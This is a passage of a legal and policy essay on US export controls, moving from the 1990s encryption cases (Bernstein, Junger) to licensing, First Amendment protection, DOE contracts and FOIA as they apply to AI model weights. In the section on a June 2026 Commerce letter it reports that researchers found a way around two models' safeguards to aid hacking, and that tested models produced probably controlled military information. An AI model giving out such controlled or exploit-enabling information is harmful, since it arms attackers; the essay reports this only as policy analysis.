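The government argued that the rules regulated what encryption software did, not what it expressed. It had not argued that publishing Snuffle would put the country in direct and immediate danger, the standard that courts drew from the Pentagon Papers case. In his dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson accepted the government's argument about function, writing that most people who want encryption code want to use it and have no interest in reading it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

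The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software was expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a program produces from source code so that a computer can run it. The judges assumed that the Commerce Department would have wanted to keep its controls on object code and hardware, but they refused to edit the regulations line by line. They therefore upheld an order that protected Bernstein's right to publish all of his code.

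Less than five months after the decision, the Ninth Circuit granted the government a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion, which then had no force as precedent (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, order of 30 September 1999). Commerce relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, and the court returned the case to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer promised that the government would not enforce parts of them. He said, for instance, that officials did not want researchers at conferences to email them after every change to an algorithm.

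Patel relied on those promises and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she found that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he faced no concrete injury for a court to remedy. In his *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein said he would be back if the government changed its mind.

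### Junger's case

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. He sued in 1996. The following year, the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were controlled. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled code. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption source code was mainly functional.

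The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share information and ideas about programming. They said that what the code can do matters later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it. National security could be such a reason, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the regulation would directly and materially reduce it.

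The evidence did not settle that question, and Commerce had just changed its rules, so the appeals court sent the case back to the district judge. Junger then settled. He said in a statement carried by LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* that he had not wanted to risk the victory he already had, though he still thought the new rules constitutionally doubtful. With the *Bernstein* opinion withdrawn, Junger's case became the leading one.

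### Is code speech?

Campaigners summarise these cases as "code is speech". Bernstein's lawyers, Cohn and Tien (2008), say the result was protection for computer programs and a ruling that the encryption regulations were unconstitutional. This fairly describes Judge Patel's decision on the earlier regulations, but no court has ruled on whether the 2000 rules are constitutional.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes more accurately that code can be speech, but a court must still ask whether the government is regulating what the code expresses or what it does. He borrows an objection to *Junger* from law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works. If that were enough to make a padlock speech, almost any object would be speech.

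In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. The cryptography cases therefore make it hard for the government to require licences from scientists under vague standards, with no deadline and no access to a court, but leave it freer to restrict a program under a precise law, with evidence of harm and a prompt hearing.

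### The retreat

President Clinton transferred export licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to Commerce at the end of 1996. Commerce generally gives more weight to trade, but encryption kept its own stricter rules and the NSA still advised on applications. For two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would give officials a way to obtain a user's key. Few customers wanted key recovery. In 1998 the government dropped the condition for 56-bit products and let banks and some other industries abroad buy stronger ones. The same year a civil-liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

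The rules of January 2000 removed most of the remaining export restrictions. After a single technical review, companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to non-government customers in all but a few countries. Anyone could post source code on the internet without a review if they notified the government.

Encryption never left the control lists entirely. Military encryption systems are still classified as munitions. Most commercial products need no individual licence, though some makers must submit technical details or annual reports. Stricter terms apply to code-breaking tools, some sales to foreign governments, and products that use unpublished methods. Exports to embargoed countries also remain restricted. Since 2021, a person who publishes source code based on standard methods has not had to notify the government.

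The lawsuits alone do not explain the retreat. *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, a lawyer's 1999 commentary for FindLaw, predicted that the *Bernstein* ruling would force the government to rethink its policy if it remained the law, which it called "a huge 'if'". The court withdrew the opinion two weeks after the White House announced the main relaxation on 16 September 1999, and the White House had been loosening the rules since 1992. The cases probably had more influence on the treatment of source code, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish it and the government risked a binding defeat if it kept fighting them.

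Commercial pressure better explains the freedom to sell finished products. In 1981, a contractor's report published by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had warned of losses if the policy did not change. By the late 1990s shops and banks were doing business on the web, and they could not safely take card numbers over a connection that a student could break. American software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers to rivals who could sell strong encryption. In 1999 more than 250 members of the House, a majority, sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. These pressures reinforced one another, because foreign competition would have mattered much less if few people had wanted to buy encryption.

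### What the controls achieved

Industry and its critics argued for years about how much strong encryption foreigners could already get. The most thorough count was *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues. They found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, so a determined foreign buyer could find an alternative to American software.

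The survey is weaker evidence of what most people used, because it counted an obscure product the same as a popular one. The big American companies supplied most of the world's browsers and operating systems. A foreign product might also be less secure than it appeared. In 2020, the *Washington Post* and its partners revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments for decades.

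In 2016 Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. Through public appeals and their own searches, they found 865 products from 55 countries, about 63% of them from outside the United States. Because the main controls had ended 16 years earlier, this cannot show that the controls drove the industry abroad. It does suggest that the United States could not restore them effectively on its own.

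The controls also left weaknesses in software long after the rules had changed. In March 2015, researchers at Microsoft and in France and Spain disclosed a flaw called FREAK. Many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and an attacker who could intercept a connection could make faulty browsers use them. The attacker could then break such a key with roughly $100 of rented computing. The researchers demonstrated the flaw on the NSA's public website. A University of Michigan team scanned websites across the internet and found that 36.7% of those with browser-trusted certificates accepted the weak keys.

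Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reported a related flaw. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those that offered secure connections would accept a different kind of export-grade key. Most of these sites relied on the same published number. After a week of calculations based on that number, the team could break individual connections in about a minute.

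Both studies measured how many sites were exposed, and neither found that criminals had used the flaws widely. Programmers and website operators share the blame, because they had been free to remove the weak keys since 2000. But the weak keys existed only because the government had required a weaker product for foreigners. The policy depended on Americans and foreigners continuing to use separate versions, but on the internet they connected to the same machines.

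### What delay may have been worth

The government defended licensing on national security grounds, though it never claimed that licensing would keep encryption from everyone. In Bernstein's case, a State Department official told the court that encryption could hide the messages of foreign armed forces, terrorists and drug smugglers, and that its spread would deprive the United States of information vital to its security. In the early disputes, officials had instead argued that research might alert foreign governments to flaws in their own codes, or help them attack American equipment, some of which had been in service since soon after the Second World War.

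On this view, a few years' delay could be valuable even if it was certain to end. Most people keep the default settings in their software, and their messages remained readable for as long as the encryption supplied with it was weak. The controls could therefore preserve a great deal of intelligence even if they failed to stop any expert from using strong encryption. NSA also learned from licence applications how American products worked before foreigners bought them.

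Outsiders cannot check how much intelligence this yielded, because the successes are secret. The National Academies committee could judge this better than most, because 13 of its 16 members received classified briefings. It concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them. The members who were briefed added that the classified details were not essential to the public argument.

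NSA probably missed the years when it could read protected messages more cheaply. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to weaken or get around commercial encryption. Bellovin thinks that the country nevertheless gained from NSA's defeat, and that the agency had "won by losing". For example, drug dealers in the 1990s bought mobile phones that copied other people's identities to make anonymous calls. Phone networks ended this fraud by using cryptography to check each phone.

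## Applying export licensing to model weights

The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), still runs the licensing system it applied to encryption in the 1990s. The system covers goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. It can cover a file of model weights only until the owner publishes the file. In June 2026 the department went further and applied the system to two AI models that people could use only through hosted services.

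### Publication ends the control

Under BIS's *Part 734*, export rules stop applying to unclassified technology or software once it is published, meaning that someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting a file on a public website is enough. Berkeley Lab, one of DOE's national laboratories, gives much the same definition in its export guidance. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, but none for model weights.

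A laboratory may need a licence to send unpublished weights to a foreign university, but export controls do not cover weights it has put on the internet, where the same university can download them. Licensing therefore restricts only unreleased weights. Excluding published information makes sense for industrial know-how, because companies have commercial reasons to keep it private and officials can do little about information that everyone already has. A public laboratory that ordinarily publishes its results has no such reason, so the exclusion removes most of the control over its models.

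BIS could write a third exception for dangerous weights. Publishing them would then require a licence, which is the kind of requirement Bernstein challenged, and BIS still could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

Export rules do not apply to the results of fundamental research, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them. The definition of fundamental research resembles the one in NSDD-189 but adds that the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor's right to block publication would normally count as such a restriction. However, scientists at federally funded research and development centres, which include nearly all of DOE's national laboratories, keep the exemption while their own institution reviews the work for release. These laboratories can therefore test a model before release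 without bringing its weights under export control.

If the laboratory then decides to withhold the weights, the exemption ends. A laboratory that withholds a model because it might be dangerous therefore takes on legal duties it would have avoided by publishing. Those duties may be light, because BIS requires licences mainly for items on its Commerce Control List. All other items are classed as EAR99, and their owners can send them to most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed countries, some blacklisted organisations or weapons programmes.

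### Deemed exports

An export can also occur without anything being sent abroad. If a US laboratory gives controlled technology to a foreign person (a term that excludes US permanent residents), the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Giving such technology to the student on the example project inside the laboratory would be a deemed export.

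The rule on deemed exports covers technology and source code but not object code. When BIS wrote a control on model weights in 2025, it listed them as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. However, weights look more like object code, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. If BIS treated them as object code, a laboratory could give a copy to a foreign student in the United States without making a deemed export, though sending the file abroad would still be an ordinary export.

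On that view, the rules apply to the example model as follows:

| What the laboratory does | Do export rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | No, once they are public |
| Shares them with the student while the whole team intends to publish | No, if the work is fundamental research |
| Decides to keep them, then gives the student a copy | Yes, as a deemed export |
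| Decides to keep them, then sends a copy to a foreign university | Yes, as an ordinary export |
| Hosts the model and lets foreign scientists use it | Probably not, but the government claimed otherwise in June 2026 |

Even when the answer is yes, the laboratory needs a licence only if the weights are on the control list, BIS restricts the recipient or the intended use, or BIS has told the laboratory that it needs one.

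### The control on weights of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mostly about advanced chips. The rule also added model weights to the control list under classification number 4E091, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and an exemption for published weights. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the entry as covering certain advanced closed-weight models. As under the general rule, a developer above the threshold could still escape the control by publishing the weights.

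The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced with listed American chips or computers. It expressly included versions that had been fine-tuned or compressed by storing each parameter less precisely, so a developer could not avoid the rule by making small changes to the file. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the rule also presumed that some cloud-computing services would lead to unauthorised exports of listed models.

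The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told his officials not to enforce it. BIS had not completed the formal steps to rescind the rule, though many accounts describe it as rescinded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later found that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. It also concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule intended to rescind parts of the framework, but had withdrawn it by 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI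 Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)). In August 2026, the section on foreign-made weights was still in the published regulations.

The example model's training run of about 1.2 × 10²³ operations is roughly 1/800 of the 10²⁶ export threshold, so full enforcement would not have affected it. At the prices assumed earlier, a final training run at the threshold would cost around $170 million instead of $200,000. The threshold was aimed at the largest general-purpose models, but a specialist model could be dangerous with far less training compute. The same administration had set its reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations, just below the example model's total.

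### The letter of 12 June 2026

In 2026, Commerce turned to a quicker method, the "is-informed" letter, by which BIS can privately notify one company that it needs a licence for something that no published rule restricts. On 12 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had just released. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or provide it to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

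Officials were worried about hacking. According to press reports, an American company had warned the government that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users might then be able to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them.

Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but kept it in full for Fable 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Fable 5 would return with new classifiers, programs that detect and block certain requests. Anthropic warned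 that the classifiers would temporarily divert some routine coding work to an older model. The company also promised the government access to future models before release. Neither side explained which of these changes had satisfied officials.

Kessler defended the letter before a House committee in July, saying it had not gone through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval for an is-informed letter. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. His account may be true, but the government did not publish the evaluation, and the agencies that might have questioned it had no formal part in the decision. BIS could send a similar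 letter about a model from a national laboratory without consulting the department that owned the laboratory.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the BIS regulations allows BIS to send an "is informed" letter when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

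Neither power fits the letter well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce did not say which military-intelligence uses it feared. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence worldwide.

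Commerce also had to assume that Anthropic exports a model when it answers a foreign user's question. The user receives an answer but no weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still posted on its website, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not a release. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, though the bill's sponsors may only want to remove doubt.

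The government's best reply is probably that people can use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training an imitation on them. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model begins to resemble transferring it. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the regulations explicitly exclude object code but do not mention hosted models.

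The review also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software. This argument is weak because the public could use the models but could not obtain the weights or pass them on.

A narrower theory would treat some individual answers as exports. If a model gives a foreign user information required to produce a controlled item, the rules may cover that information whether a person or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to publicly available models from four American developers. In at least one category, each model produced information that probably falls under the separate controls on military technology. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so they could not confirm that the information was accurate.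 This theory has a firmer basis in the regulations, but it would justify controls on particular answers, not a licence requirement for a whole model.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, while the case was still pending. The withdrawal gave the government a good argument that the case was moot, so the legal question may stay open until BIS sends another such letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for testing models before release.

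### How this differed from encryption licensing

The encryption rules were public and applied to every exporter, whereas the letter to Anthropic applied to one company and became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. The older system was not especially fair, but cryptographers could read its rules before acting.

The new control was far more effective, while it lasted, than the encryption rules had been. Encryption spread abroad despite those rules, but Anthropic kept the weights of both models, so it could stop people everywhere from using them, and Americans lost access too.

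Anthropic's new classifiers resemble the weakened encryption products of the 1990s because they limit the model for everyone in order to satisfy export officials. But the company can adjust or remove its classifiers, while the weak encryption keys remained long after the export rules ended.

The letter worked because Anthropic hosted the models and had not published their weights. BIS might send a letter just before an open release, but section 744.22 applies only to items already subject to the export rules. A university about to publish weights from fundamental research could reply that BIS had no jurisdiction. Arcee AI would find that harder to argue for Genesis-Science-1, because it would have to show that a company's product development counts as fundamental research. If a developer ignored the letter and posted the weights, it could argue that they were now published, and the government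 could argue that posting them was an unlicensed export, but the regulations do not clearly settle which is right.

### Are weights speech?

If BIS tried to stop someone from publishing weights, a court would have to decide whether the First Amendment applies. The cryptography cases allow either answer, because the judges held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether it protects object code.

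Rozenshtein firmly classes weights with object code rather than source code. He compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't interpret the weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. Rozenshtein also considers the argument that weights are scientific data, like the raw output of a seismograph, which the law may protect even if nobody can read it unaided. He answers that people publish and use weights mainly as instructions for a machine. This answer is less convincing for a genome model, because biologists may study its weights to find out what patterns in DNA it has learned.

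Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not weights. They overstate *Bernstein*'s support for this view by treating the court as having denied protection to object code. The judges left that question open because the record contained no evidence of how people might use object code to express ideas. In the 2001 DVD case, another appeals court presumed that both source code and object code were protected when programmers used them to communicate. Showing that weights resemble object code is therefore not enough to show that the First Amendment doesn't protect them.

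In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, rejects the comparison with code altogether and argues that a language model's weights are data representing a large collection of human speech. Its developers choose what goes into that collection, much as an editor does, so he argues that a law restricting the weights should have to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by noting that nobody can read the numbers in a digital photograph either.

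The photograph shows that unreadable data can be speech. But software turns the photograph's file back into the one picture the photographer took, while a model can produce countless outputs that its developers never considered. Paradis acknowledges that language models don't convey particular ideas as a sentence does, but thinks current law doesn't require them to. His argument would still give the example model little help, because he expressly excludes models of subjects such as protein folding, which he assumes get whatever protection scientific data gets. DNA sequences are not human speech, so a genome model's developers would have to base a speech claim on their own choice of sequences.

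The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, extends the encryption cases to the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It argues that people need access to good software to speak freely, and that officials should not restrict such tools without clear and fair standards. The complaint about standards is strong, because unlimited official discretion was one of the main faults the judges found in *Bernstein*. The claim that "code is speech" applies less well, because Bernstein wanted other scientists to read his program, whereas Anthropic's customers saw neither source code nor weights. They lost the use of a tool, and perhaps access to its answers. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a First Amendment right to use a model, but that is different from a right to publish one.

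In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the latest appeals court ruling on code, the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use communicates ideas. New Jersey had banned the distribution of files for 3D-printing guns to residents without a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, lost because its complaint did not say enough about what its many files were and how people used them.

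The Third Circuit criticised *Junger* for comparing code to sheet music, because music has no purely functional use. In April it refused to rehear the New Jersey case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the appeals courts.

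The Third Circuit's approach suits weights better than a distinction between source code and object code, because people publish the same file for different reasons. A university that posted the example model with a paper so that other scientists could test its claims would have good evidence of expressive use, while someone who posted it purely as a design tool would have much less. Under *Junger*, a court might ask only whether weights can convey information to specialists.

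A university that won this point might still lose the case. If the judges treated the rule as aimed at what the model does, they would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger*, and the result would depend on the evidence of harm. Tests showing that a model gave trained biologists substantial help towards making a weapon would be strong evidence, whereas the amount of computing used to train it would be weak evidence. A licensing scheme would also have to avoid the procedural faults of the encryption rules.

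### Unpublished weights and foreign collaborators

Licensing is more useful when a laboratory wants to share unpublished weights with a few partners abroad, because the sender and recipients are known and neither side wants to publish the weights.

By default, though, export law would barely restrict the example model. No entry on the control list clearly covers it. BIS controls some technology for producing dangerous pathogens, but only technology "required" for that purpose, and a general genome model probably does not qualify. The weights would most likely be EAR99, so the laboratory could send them to a university in most countries without a license. If the laboratory had instead trained an unclassified model on methods of producing plutonium or enriched uranium, DOE's export rules would probably apply in place of BIS's.

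If tests showed that the example model was dangerous, BIS could send the laboratory an is-informed letter, or it could put the weights in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list, while it decided on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests the temporary category for AI models because it would show every developer what the government was worried about. An entry for biological models could borrow the 2025 rule's language on fine-tuned and compressed copies, but it should define the models by test results instead of the computing used to train them.

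BIS could attach conditions to each licence, such as naming the institution that receives the weights, setting security standards, forbidding further transfers and requiring deletion when the project ends. Officials had no such arrangement ready in 2012 for sharing the details of the H5N1 studies. Reviewing recipients one by one would be slow for hundreds of laboratories but manageable for three or four.

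The partners would have to plan for this early. If the university agrees before training to let the laboratory block publication, its work may no longer count as fundamental research, and the student's access could become a deemed export from that day. The partners could instead voluntarily submit the research to government review, because the regulations still treat such research as intended for publication if the team follows the outcome. If the partners later decide to withhold the weights, foreign partners may already hold copies that they received lawfully, and a new licence requirement would not recover them. The laboratory should therefore keep the only full set of weights until the partners have decided on release.

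Hosting the model for foreign collaborators avoids most of these difficulties. Under BIS's older opinions the laboratory would need no licence, though after the June letter it would be wise to ask BIS for a written opinion. The laboratory would also have to prevent the model from giving foreign users controlled information about pathogens. National laboratories already use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training, secure systems and audits, according to Just Security. A laboratory could extend such a plan to a hosted model by recording what users ask.

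A licence would still leave large gaps. Once the weights are abroad, BIS has to rely on the recipient's honesty and the threat of penalties. A transfer between two Americans inside the country is not an export, so the rules would not have stopped someone like Bruce Ivins from getting a copy from a colleague. They also do nothing once a researcher has put the weights online, whether or not the laboratory agreed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave a similar example, since replaced, of a scientist whose DOE grant required clearance before publication. Export controls did not cover the paper, but publishing it without clearance would break the terms of the grant and could bring penalties under other laws.

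## Withholding by the owner: contracts, release approval and information requests

The inventors of SILEX, the H5N1 researchers and the cryptographers all had their own copies of the work the government wanted to restrict. A government that holds the only copy of a model can decline to post the weights without restraining anyone's speech.

The rules that affect an owner's decision to withhold a model come from laboratory contracts, the Department of Energy's policy on publishing research, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The people who drafted these rules mostly had software, reports and office files in mind.

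### Who owns a laboratory's model

Contractors run almost all of DOE's national laboratories, so the scientists who train a model there are usually not government employees. The government normally owns their work anyway. DOE's standard contract clause, *Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024), gives the government ownership of all technical data and computer software that the contractor first produces under the contract, and lets DOE inspect this work and order the contractor to deliver it. The *FFDG Prime Contract* (2024) for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, contains the same clause.

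The clause does not mention weights. It defines software as instructions that make a computer perform an operation, together with the source code, algorithms and formulae needed to produce a program. It counts databases as technical data. Weights resemble data, but they also resemble part of a program because the model cannot run without them. The government owns them either way, but the classification matters when a laboratory wants to give the model away, because the clause's simple procedure for doing that covers only software.

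### Permission to release

Under that procedure, a laboratory that wants to publish software under an open-source licence must notify each DOE programme that paid a substantial share of the cost. If a programme does not reply within two weeks, the laboratory may treat this as consent. A programme can also approve all its software in advance. If a programme objects, the laboratory must consult the department's patent lawyers, who may still approve the release. Any other federal agency that contributed money must also agree, where practicable.

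Software that a laboratory sells to a few customers gets more review than software it releases to everyone as open source. To sell licences, the laboratory must ask permission to assert copyright, usually with a plan to bring the software to market within five years, and must declare whether export controls or treaties apply. DOE must refuse if release would harm national security, American competitiveness or one of its own programmes. The open-source procedure has no such list of grounds for refusal, although classification and export law still apply.

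That is reasonable for a plotting program, but for a model whose dangers appear only in tests, the decision depends too heavily on whoever happens to read the notice that fortnight. A DOE programme could fix this without new legislation by telling its laboratories that it objects to any release of biological model weights until it has seen the test results.

Journal articles need no approval under the clause, so scientists can publish a description of a model while its weights are still awaiting approval. The same paragraph lists websites and repositories among the places where scientific works may appear. It covers works that scientists have "composed", a word that describes a text better than the output of a training run, although a laboratory might argue that weights posted alongside a paper are part of the paper.

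### Results that companies may keep confidential

A company and a national laboratory often work together under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Federal law lets DOE protect commercially valuable results of such an agreement from disclosure for up to five years. DOE's award rules, on FindLaw, describe similar protection lasting "typically up to five years" for some other research programmes. A laboratory needs its partner's consent to release CRADA software as open source, unless the agreement already provides for the release.

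Unlike ordinary withholding, this protection has an end date. But it exists for commercial reasons, so a harmless model with paying customers could qualify more easily than a dangerous one that nobody would buy. Five years is also much longer than the few months by which open general-purpose models trail closed ones. When the protection ends, the laboratory loses one ground for refusing to disclose the weights, but its expiry does not require the laboratory to publish them.

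Much will depend on the wording of individual agreements. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) presented plans for its Genesis Mission models team to draft intellectual-property terms for "lightweight agreements" with industry. Those terms would be a natural place for a standard clause on who may release the weights and after which tests.

### What the department requires laboratories to publish

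On 5 August 2026, two days before it launched its open models initiative, the Department of Energy approved a new order on research results. *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) requires the public to have access to such results "immediately, consistent with applicable access limitations", and defines "immediately" as "as soon as practicable following publication". Under that definition, the order speeds up access to published work but does not set a date by which a laboratory must publish.

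The order's list of research products includes articles, technical reports, theses, data and software, but not model weights. It defines scientific software as source code, algorithms, scripts, workflows and executable programs. Weights fit more easily under scientific data, which includes digital research data generated through DOE-funded work. Partly trained models probably fall outside the order, because it excludes preliminary results. The previous order, from 2024, still binds laboratories whose contracts incorporate it until the department changes those contracts.

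Every project must have a data management plan approved by the DOE office that sponsors it. The plan must address any limits on sharing, including limits for security, privacy or competitiveness. If the team does not intend to share its data, the plan should explain how others could check the results. If weights do count as scientific data, a laboratory that withheld them would therefore have to give a reason in writing, and might offer hosted access so that others could check its results.

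The order also requires a laboratory to notify both the office that funded the work and the office that oversees the laboratory before publishing completed research that falls under a restricted topic in DOE's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, the department's guide to sensitive fields. The laboratory does not have to wait for their permission.

Reporting a result to the Department of Energy (DOE) does not make it public. DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) says it collects closed-source code "for preservation purposes only", and it does not distribute the code. Protected reports go to a search service separate from the public one. DOE could therefore build a complete archive of its laboratories' models without letting the public download any of them. DOE's AI compliance plan (Department of Energy, 2025) promotes sharing models "internally", through working groups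 of its staff and laboratories.

### Unclassified but controlled

Two labels limit the circulation of information that is not secret. The broader one, controlled unclassified information (CUI), replaced a confusing set of agency labels such as "official use only". Under the Department of Energy's definition, an official can apply it only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits the agency to control the information, so it is not enough that a document seems sensitive. The label also does not cover information that a university or company produced for itself and keeps on its own systems.

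No category of controlled unclassified information (CUI) appears to cover model weights as such. Some weights would still qualify, for example because they contain a company's confidential information or because export law controls them. The CUI label governs how to handle weights that another rule already restricts, but it gives a laboratory no new ground for restricting them.

Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) is narrower and has a firmer legal basis. The Atomic Energy Act lets DOE restrict certain unclassified details of nuclear weapons, and of nuclear facilities and their security, if releasing them could significantly increase the risk of theft, sabotage or illegal weapons production. A model trained on a plutonium plant's security plans might contain such details, but a genome model would not.

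The directive NSDD-189 leaves unclassified fundamental research unrestricted unless a statute provides otherwise. That exception covers UCNI and some CUI categories, which rest on statutes, but other CUI categories rest only on regulations or policy. If an agency used one of those to stop a university from publishing fundamental research, it would be creating a category between classified and unrestricted, which the directive left out. The conflict with the directive is weaker inside a national laboratory, where the government owns the results and its contractor may withhold them.

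### Gilmore's request for laboratory software

Anyone may make a FOIA request without giving a reason, and the agency cannot attach conditions to what it releases. If a request for the weights succeeded, it would therefore amount to an open-weight release.

The closest precedent began in December 1993, when John Gilmore, the activist who had posted Ralph Merkle's encryption paper, asked DOE for the source code of a program called CLERVER. Sandia National Laboratories had written the program so that engineers in different cities could work on the same drawings by video conference. Gilmore planned to put the code on the internet. DOE refused his request, and he sued.

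In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the refusal on several grounds. FOIA covers only "agency records", which an agency must have created or obtained and must control when it receives the request. Five months before Gilmore's request, DOE had let Sandia Corporation, which ran the laboratory, assert copyright in the program. DOE had kept only a licence to use the program, so in Orrick's view DOE no longer controlled it. The company was not an agency either, because Lockheed Martin owned it, its staff were not federal employees, and DOE did not supervise its daily work.

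Orrick added that CLERVER would not have been an agency record even if DOE had owned it, because the program revealed nothing about how the department worked or made decisions. He also held that FOIA's exemption for confidential business information would have protected it. Sandia had earned about $164,000 in royalties from one licensee, and nobody would pay for a program that was free online. The Department of Justice called this the first decision to expressly recognise the competitive harm of disclosing valuable copyrighted software.

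A laboratory that withheld a model because it was dangerous could rely on much less of this reasoning. The government owns laboratory work unless it gives up its rights, and Orrick accepted that records the government owns by contract can be agency records even while a contractor holds them. To be in Sandia's position, the laboratory would need permission to assert copyright. DOE grants that permission to help bring products to market, so a model that the laboratory intends to keep off the market is a poor candidate. Whether anyone can own copyright in weights is also unsettled, because a training program, rather than a human author, sets the numbers.

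### Are weights an agency record?

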